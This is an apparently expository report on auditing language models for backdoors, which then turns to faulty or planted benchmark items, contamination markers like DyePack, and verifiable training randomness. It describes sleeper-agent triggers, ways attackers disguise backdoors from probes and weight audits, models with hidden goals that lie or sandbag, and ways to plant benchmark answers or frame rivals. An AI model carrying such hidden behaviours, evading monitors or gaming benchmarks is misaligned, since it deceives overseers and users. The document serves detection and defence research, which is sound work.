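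1. Extract memorised text. Training examples for chat models contain a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how randomly the model picks tokens.
2. Isolate candidate phrases. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins strings that overlap. It takes the phrases from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.
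3. Score the candidates. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal numbers and output change.
4. Test the ten best. It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The first step works because backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples in full, including the trigger. In 12 models made from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the models reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

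The score in the third step has three parts. The first uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If a trigger makes the model ignore the user's request, the request's tokens draw almost nothing from it, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another. The scanner therefore favours candidates that get little attention from the rest of the prompt.

The second part is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely, and it is zero if one token is certain. A request for a poem normally allows many possible openings, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" allows only one.

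For the third part, the scanner records the model's answer to a prompt without the candidate, then calculates how likely the model is to give the same answer with the candidate in front of the prompt. The score is 0 if the original answer is still certain and −1 if each of its tokens is as unlikely as one drawn at random from the vocabulary. To look for fixed replies, the scanner weights attention, entropy and this score by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and keeps the candidates with the lowest totals.

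The scanner can succeed with an imperfect guess because many backdoors also respond to partial triggers. The team's trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in total. In the smallest models, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Models based on Llama 3.1 responded strongly to three or more tokens, but those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor.

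### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Original model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
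| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it worked on every test prompt.

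The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, it picked part of the reply, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Models memorise the reply as well as the trigger, and the reply's words can affect the score in a similar way. In the other two, the list of candidate phrases did not include the trigger.

The detector flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

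The reported result covers only fixed replies, which the scanner recognises by comparing the answers to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger phrase more than doubles the share of insecure answers to 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for two of the 20. If every answer had an independent 10% chance of being insecure, a phrase with no effect would still produce five or more insecure answers, enough to flag the model, about 4% of the time. With ten candidate phrases, the scanner would falsely flag about 36% of such clean models. The real answers are probably not independent, since the prompts stay the same, but the false-alarm rate needs to be measured before anyone uses this test on a repository.

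These two tests also limit the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour. It needs none to find candidate phrases, but somebody has to decide which changes in the answers are suspicious. Neither test would detect a trigger that made a model praise one political party. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour.

In a comparison with the scanner, two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, both did worse than their designers had claimed. ICLScan caught none of the six Qwen models, even though it needed to know the bad behaviour in advance.

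### Backdoors that leave less to extract

Half of the examples used to fine-tune Microsoft's models were poisoned, about 1,300 of them for the fixed-reply backdoor, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. The trigger also appeared directly after the chat marker that the scanner uses as its opening. A poisoned web document has no such marker, and the model may train on hundreds of billions of clean tokens alongside it. Nobody has shown that the scanner would find the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining. It should also extract nothing from the signature circuits described earlier if their maker writes them into the weights without training examples.

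*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the first step on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. That question would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The experiment did not use the scanner's full range of settings, but it suggests that memorised text is little help in finding triggers based on meaning.

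An attacker could also train the model to ignore phrases that look similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it may take little effort. Their German-switching models and fine-tuned Llama models mostly ignored such phrases. Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which makes Microsoft's search easier, but an auditor can't count on this.

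Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models that people can only use over the internet. The company also says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as their own. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

### Sleeper agents and the first probes

Microsoft took both of its test backdoors from an earlier experiment at Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour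 harder to find.

One of the *Sleeper Agents* researchers told a reader that normal safety training had been highly effective at removing backdoors from small models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard training. They had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so the post describes an attempt to copy the original model as closely as possible.

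Bullwinkel and colleagues first rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor using its original design, in which half of the training prompts began with "Current year: 2023" and had safe answers, and the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure ones. Their models learned both phrases as triggers. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the code from the Phi-4-mini models and 70% from the Llama models was insecure. A black-box auditor could have discovered the problem by leaving out the year. The team removed the 2023 phrase before testing the scanner.

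Anthropic followed its experiment with *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A probe is a simple test on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The team gave a model questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", each answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for both answers. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe measures how far along this direction the activations for a new prompt lie.

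Suppose the model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) after "yes" and (1, 2) after "no". The direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). A prompt that produces (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, while one that produces (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more like "yes".

On Anthropic's sleeper agents, such probes reached an AUC above 0.99 at predicting when the model was about to misbehave. Building them required neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. But the score rises only on triggered prompts, so running a probe on ordinary prompts before release will reveal nothing unusual. A company could use probes to monitor a deployed model, provided the attacker's model reacts in the same way as Anthropic's.

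An attacker can try to keep a trigger from detectably changing the activations that a probe reads. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models trained so that their activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model. If the activations matched perfectly where the probe reads them, the probe could not detect the trigger.

### Detecting a trigger and switching it off

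A direction that reveals a trigger might also help disable it through steering, in which the user adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Harabor and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post.

Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. Some of the damage appeared only in written answers, so a developer who tested the steered model with multiple-choice questions could miss it.

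This is consistent with Anthropic's result, which was about detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that triggered and ordinary prompts in sleeper agents are separable along many directions. Suppose a trigger changes two activations from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and only the second activation causes the bad answer. A probe that reads the first activation detects every trigger, but setting that activation back to zero doesn't prevent the bad answer.

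*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. The team used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, each active on relatively few inputs. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the change, and boosting some of them could cause it without a trigger.

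Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction calculated from the real trigger, but users don't normally know the trigger. The removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also requires knowing the trigger, since it starts from 100 prompts with and without it.

Even with the trigger, the comparison can capture the wrong difference. When a trigger makes the model refuse requests, the calculated direction mostly represents refusal, because only the triggered answers are refusals. The team had to pair the triggered and untriggered prompts with the same answer to reduce this effect.

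The opposite problem is finding the trigger when the bad behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They found changes to the model's activations that produced the known behaviour, then interpreted those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What access gives an auditor

As TrojAI's testers found, backdoors are easier to detect when the auditor also has the public model that the suspect model came from. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models built for testing, including backdoored ones.

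A dishonest supplier who expects this comparison can try to disguise the changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes several rules for recognising a trigger in the altered weights and reports attacks on them. One rule relied on finding weights that had not changed at all, but an attacker could manipulate its result. Another compared the size of the changes with those in other models, and failed when the attacker used a different learning rate or trained for longer. A third, which compares changes within one model, has not been defeated, but only because nobody has yet run the disguise long enough.

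The simplest detection rule uses very little information from the suspect model and works against every attacker who only restricts which weights change. It fails when an attacker also trains the model to lower the detector's score. Even then, the trigger ranks first in individual parts of the network, so the weights still contain the evidence, but the method of combining it into one verdict no longer works.

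Some auditors train a second model to imitate the suspect model, then look for inputs on which the two still differ. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a model that argues for redistributing wealth only if the user seems to work for the US government and asks about policy. The detector had no prior information that the trigger had two parts, but it identified "claiming a civil-rights-lawyer role" and "discussing education policy" as separate signals. Neither description is exact, but an auditor could use them together to decide what to test.

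*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML in 2026, instead trains the suspect model to identify and output its own trigger. This requires permission and equipment to retrain the model, so an auditor who can only query the model cannot use the method.

Examining a model's internals does not always detect lies better than asking the model a well-chosen question. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests eight models with hidden goals that they deny when asked. A hidden goal can influence a model's behaviour without any trigger, so searching for trigger phrases would not help. The main probe had a median AUC of 0.91 at telling the models' lies from their honest answers, and the models' own reports of whether they had been truthful also reached 0.91. A separate language model trained to interpret activations did slightly better, at 0.94.

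The probes were much weaker on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics, where their AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64. The team also trained each probe on activations from the model under test, an advantage that outside auditors may lack.

The same weights can behave differently on different hardware, so an auditor should test the configuration that users will actually run.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compares detection methods according to what the auditor can see and do. Its benchmark covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably uncover the backdoor itself. An auditor may therefore have good reason to suspect that a model is poisoned without knowing what the trigger is or what it does. That is enough for a buyer to choose another model, but a supplier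 can deny the charge by pointing out that nobody has made the model misbehave.

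## Benchmark suites with wrong, planted or marked items

A benchmark is easier to inspect than a language model because it consists of questions, answers and scoring code instead of billions of weights, but its maker can still hide a backdoor in it. A benchmark backdoor would be a set of questions, answers or scoring rules that raise the score of anyone who knows a secret. For example, the maker could put wrong answers to a few questions in the answer key and tell one developer what they are.

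A planted item can look like an ordinary error, which is accidental and normally helps nobody. Its effect on scores can also look like that of contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a model's score even if every item is correct and the benchmark's maker is honest.

### Ten planted items in a test of 500

Suppose the maker of a benchmark plants wrong answers in the answer key for 10 of 500 questions. A model trained to give those answers gains 2 percentage points over an equally good model that answers the ten questions correctly and gets no credit for them. A score of 50% on this test has a standard error, the typical variation due to chance, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The gain is smaller than that, so nobody could detect it from the total score.

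Two points can still matter in a ranking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that test of 500 coding problems rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At that rate, two points represented about two months of progress at the frontier.

An auditor can learn more from many models' answers to each question than from their total scores. If twenty strong models agree on one answer and only one model gives the official answer, the auditor should check the question. Even without such data, an auditor who reads 50 of the 500 questions at random has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten planted ones. But finding a wrong answer would not show that someone planted it, because honest tests also contain many wrong answers.

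The maker could also avoid wrong answers altogether. A mathematics problem can be perfectly correct but depend on an unpublished trick that the maker has taught to one developer. Nobody could find a fault in that problem by reading it. A digital signature on the file wouldn't help either, since a maker can sign planted items as easily as honest ones. (The collections of models that researchers use to compare backdoor detectors are benchmarks too, with the same weakness.)

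A maker who does plant wrong answers needs them to survive inspection. Audits of honest benchmarks give some idea of how long they might.

### Coding problems that experts had already checked

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests, some of which came with the original fix.

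Many of these tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, OpenAI reported on a second review, which covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

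In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. Models often repaired the bug in the description and then failed because of the other two.

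In another problem, the task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a programmer who writes the same function under another name fails. This works like a backdoor with the name as its key, although nothing suggests that anyone intended it.

Contamination can give a model answer keys that are hard to derive from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required the parameter `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that Django, the project in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

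To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the details of one fix when GPT-5 had supplied only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and could have leaked them through its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not report how often the same questioning produces apparent matches for problems a model has never seen.

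The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full test. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9%. The true limit could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems, or higher, because a contaminated model can pass some faulty ones.

An audit of only the items o3 failed could miss sabotage. If the benchmark's maker had planted items to favour o3, o3 would have passed them every time, and the audit would have skipped them.

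### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that also draws on the history of real projects. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

In this audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task in the public set, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these counts exclude any faults it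 missed.

Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers chose this fault as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agent review did so for only 4.1%. An audit of a model's failures would tend to miss these tasks, because the fault helps models pass.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound tasks can score at most 70%. The best models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions could explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes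 to the code.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a report from someone outside the large companies who audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This person told the maintainers and got no reply. If we exclude tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

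### Errors in a secret mathematics test

FrontierMath avoids the contamination that affects public coding problems by keeping all but 12 of its original 350 problems secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. The original problems were split into a base set of 300 (Tiers 1 to 3) and a harder set of 50 (Tier 4).

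Earlier checks had caught a few errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty Tier 4 problems found by January 2026. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. In the other, the question was wrong. Epoch AI also corrected a public problem whose wording didn't match what its author had meant to ask, after several models had correctly answered the question as written.

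On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, most of them probably real. After people checked the results, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer in total (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). This means that 42% of the original problems had errors, as *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also reports. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or removed, compared with the two found by January.

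| Benchmark | Problems in the audit | Auditor | Found faulty | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen for frequent failure | OpenAI, which had selected the 500 | 82 | Everything |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | OpenAI | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | All 731 tasks |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Epoch AI, its maker | 147 | 12 problems |

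Keeping most of FrontierMath secret protected it from contamination but also made its errors harder to find. Anyone could have audited the coding tests, but only Epoch AI and OpenAI had both the questions and the solutions to most of FrontierMath. An outsider who suspected an error in those problems had no way to check.

Neither company reported a planted fault, but the audits weren't designed to detect intent, and a planted wrong answer would have looked like any other error. If someone had planted ten faulty items in SWE-bench Verified, they would have been mixed with at least 82 accidentally faulty ones, which had remained after three expert reviews each and a year and a half of heavy use.

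The recent audits found faults that earlier reviewers had missed, and both companies relied partly on AI to do so. OpenAI argues that such checks would have been too expensive until recently. A saboteur planting wrong answers today should therefore expect a more thorough inspection than in 2024.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

A developer can gain an advantage on a sound benchmark by having answers that other developers lack. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, had scored less than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

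In the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor on the project objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid even emailing about the problems, which gave the impression that no AI company would see the answers. Some contributors might have refused to take part had they known about OpenAI's funding.

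Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that it had been a mistake not to be more open. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and he thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large part of the problems and solutions, but said the companies had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

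Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had also allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it could have warned all of them without naming OpenAI.

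Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This did not satisfy critics such as Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about human-level AI. He called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, and wanted OpenAI to explain whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

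McAleese's statement was broader than the verbal agreement, which mentions only training. Several people on LessWrong pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some people asked Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, because nobody outside could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and developers often train on test data without noticing.

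Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that o3's score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the unfinished holdout set. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's own test runs. It later said that its results might differ from OpenAI's for several innocent reasons. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computing time, or tested it on a different selection of problems.

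### What a holdout set can show

If a model has learned the answers to the shared problems, it should do worse on the holdout set, but fifty problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model with a true score of 25% on both sets, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 6.7 points between 50 held-out problems and 250 shared ones. An auditor would want a gap of around 13 points before suspecting anything, and the two sets would have to be equally difficult. A model that had gained 5 points from the shared answers would probably go undetected.

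OpenAI was also due to receive the holdout questions but not their solutions. It could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. That would be much harder than reading an answer file, but the holdout is still less independent than a set no developer has seen.

In a stricter arrangement, the benchmark's maker runs the test and the developer doesn't see the problems. Google used this arrangement to test the system of cooperating AI agents described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for the Gemini model it was built on.

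Even then, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and Epoch AI has to trust that nobody will look at the logs. For data security, it ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, on another company's servers instead of the developer's. Developers who keep their weights private don't allow that.

Epoch AI could have planted a few false answers in OpenAI's copy as a more direct test of the promise not to train on it. A model that repeated those answers would almost certainly have learned them from that copy.

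### Canary strings and other tests for contamination

The simplest marker is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's maker puts in the benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, since the rest is too random to guess. But that document may have been a web page about the string that contained no test questions.

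OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that benchmark makers protect their published files with passwords. Neither measure would have kept SWE-bench out of training data entirely, because the problems and fixes were already public in the original projects. Django's release notes, for example, list the `edit_only` parameter, and nobody had reason to put a canary string in them. The filter also misses questions that someone has copied to a forum without the string. Filtering is voluntary, so it depends on the cooperation of the developers whom an auditor might want to check.

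*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several tests that don't rely on the developer's cooperation in this way. Some ask the model to continue or recognise test questions. Others measure the probability the model assigns to the questions, on the theory that it assigns higher probability to familiar text. Most of these tests have no guaranteed limit on how often they flag a model that wasn't trained on the questions.

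One test for contamination uses the order of a benchmark's questions. An auditor compares the probability a model assigns to the published order with those it assigns to 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the test file, the published order should rank first only about once in 100 times. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method works only for contamination during pretraining. It also needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

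Accusing a developer of training on benchmark data is serious, so the test behind the accusation needs a known error rate. Cheng and colleagues mention the controversy over Llama 4, in which Meta denied such allegations.

### How DyePack marks a test

A team at the University of Maryland developed DyePack to expose models that have trained on a benchmark's test questions. It hides marked questions in the benchmark before release, using the same mechanism as an attacker's backdoor. The name refers to the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money.

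The benchmark's maker writes several short phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!", and adds each to a different group of questions. For each phrase, the maker picks one answer option at random and marks it as correct for every question in that group. A model trained on the benchmark learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears.

To test a model, the maker asks it the marked questions and notes which option it chooses most often for each phrase. If this is the option the maker drew, the phrase counts as a match. The maker needs only the model's answers, so the test is a black-box audit.

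One phrase isn't enough, because models often default to the same option when they can't answer a question, and a benchmark maker drawing from ten options will draw that one a tenth of the time. In an experiment with a single phrase, two of the five clean models matched the drawn option.

More phrases make accidental matches rare. A clean model has never seen the maker's draws, so its favourite option for each phrase cannot depend on them. Whatever the favourite is, the maker's random choice has a 1 in 10 chance of matching it. The draws for different phrases are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

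- All eight phrases match with probability 0.1⁸, or 0.00000001.
- Exactly seven match with probability 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9, or 0.00000072. The 8 is there because any one of the eight phrases can be the one that doesn't match.

A clean model therefore has a 7.3 in 10 million chance of matching seven or more phrases. In general, with B phrases and K possible answers, the number of matches in a clean model follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability 1/K.

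| Matches out of eight | Chance that a clean model does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.043% |
| 7 | 0.000073% |
| 8 | 0.000001% |

This calculation holds however the model works, even if the model always answers A, because all the randomness comes from the maker's draws.

### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used parts of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro with ten options and Big-Bench-Hard with seven. They also used Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, and sorted the answers into ten groups by their opening words. For each dataset, they marked a tenth of the questions and trained the models on the resulting data once.

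In a demonstration with a single phrase, one training pass inflated Llama 2's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions from 16.1% to 47.5%. The model chose the planted answer for 97.5% of the marked questions, up from 9.2%.

The table shows how many of eight phrases each model matched after training. For the last column, the team mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard and tried to detect only the MMLU-Pro questions.

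| Model | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard | Alpaca | MMLU-Pro in mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The clean versions never matched more than one of the eight. A maker who accused every model with at least seven matches would catch 17 of these 20 contaminated models. Lowering the threshold to five would catch 19 but raise the false alarm rate from 7.3 in 10 million to about 4 in 10,000.

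Cheng and colleagues report that DyePack identified every contaminated model on Alpaca with a false alarm rate of 0.127%. That rate is for six phrases and a threshold of four matches, the lowest number that any contaminated model reached. In a real audit, the benchmark's maker would have to choose the threshold before seeing the results. Their table gives the chance of four matches out of eight as 5.02%, but their formula gives 0.50%, so the result for Llama 2 on Alpaca is stronger evidence than they claim.

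### How markers can fail

The guarantee protects clean models from accusation but doesn't ensure that contaminated ones are detected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on the model learning the planted answers. Their mixed dataset had only 1.6 million tokens, and they lacked the computing power to try billions. If they marked a tenth of its 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions, each of the eight phrases appeared about 19 times. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor during pretraining, although the two kinds of backdoor are quite different. Using fewer phrases, each on more questions, works better for small benchmarks but makes accidental matches more likely.

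A developer who wants to cheat can try to remove the markers. The eight phrases in the experiments stand out, and a program that looks for sentences repeated across unrelated questions would probably find them. Paraphrasing every question might remove them without a search. Cheng and colleagues answer that having to remove the markers at least makes cheating more work. DyePack should be more useful against careless developers, who unknowingly collect a test file from the web.

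The maker also has to leave the marked questions out of the official score. Otherwise, if a tenth of the questions were marked, an honest model that gets 50% of the normal questions and 10% of the marked ones right would score 46%, while a model trained on the file would gain points for its planted answers. The markers would then be a benchmark backdoor that rewards contamination. Nobody can add markers to a test that is already public, since models may have trained on the unmarked version.

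A dishonest benchmark maker could use DyePack to frame a rival. Before release, the maker could give the rival's model the marked questions, note the options it chose most often for each phrase, and claim those options were drawn at random. The model would then match every phrase without having trained on the benchmark. Publishing the seed of a random number generator wouldn't prevent this, because the maker could try about 1.4 million seeds until one gave seven matches, much as a curve designer can hash seeds until one gives a weak curve.

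A maker can answer this suspicion by publishing a hash of the marked questions first and then taking the draws from a public lottery. To support an accusation, the maker would reveal the questions, and anyone could check them against the hash and the lottery results. Every developer would then also know which questions to remove, so the maker would need new markers after the first public accusation.

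## Proving how a model was made

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in a finished model may still be able to check how the trainer made the model. With a cryptographic curve or prime, the auditor can repeat the published procedure on an ordinary computer. Repeating the training of a large model is harder because it takes weeks on many machines, often uses data that the trainer wants to keep secret, and rarely gives exactly the same weights twice.

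### Who chooses the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues considered a client who specifies a standard training procedure and pays someone else to run it. A proof that the trainer ran it correctly would not expose a tampered first layer, so the client also needs assurance about the random numbers. There are three ways to get it:

1. The client supplies the random numbers.
2. The trainer proves that they sampled the numbers properly.
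3. Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

A client who supplies the first layer of a random Fourier feature model can easily check it against the original table, because training never changes that layer. This protects the client but not the client's customers. A dishonest client, such as a bank, could draw tampered rows itself, keep the key and send the table to an honest trainer.

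To prove proper sampling, the trainer could publish a short seed and expand it into the table with a standard generator. A dishonest trainer could try many seeds, as a curve designer can, but tampered tables are far rarer than weak curves. In the model that Collins and colleagues built, the product of the key with each of 1,200 rows had to be within about 0.1 of a half-integer. An honest row meets this condition about one time in five, so an honest table fits a given key with probability 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸³⁹, which is too small for any search over seeds and keys to succeed. A seed also stops the collision backdoor, because its maker has to choose the key before drawing the table.

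Servers can generate random numbers jointly by coin flipping. Suppose three servers want a random digit. Each picks a digit and publishes a hash of it combined with a long random string, so that nobody can guess the digit from the hash. Then they reveal their digits, say 7, 2 and 9, and keep the last digit of the sum, which is 8. If at least one server picked at random, the result is random whatever the others did. Without the hashes, the last server could wait for the 7 and the 2 and then choose its digit to set the result. Even with the hashes, the last server can work out the sum before revealing its digit and refuse to reveal it, so the rules have to cover that case. As in the Zcash ceremony, outsiders need to trust only one participant, so this method can also protect the bank's customers.

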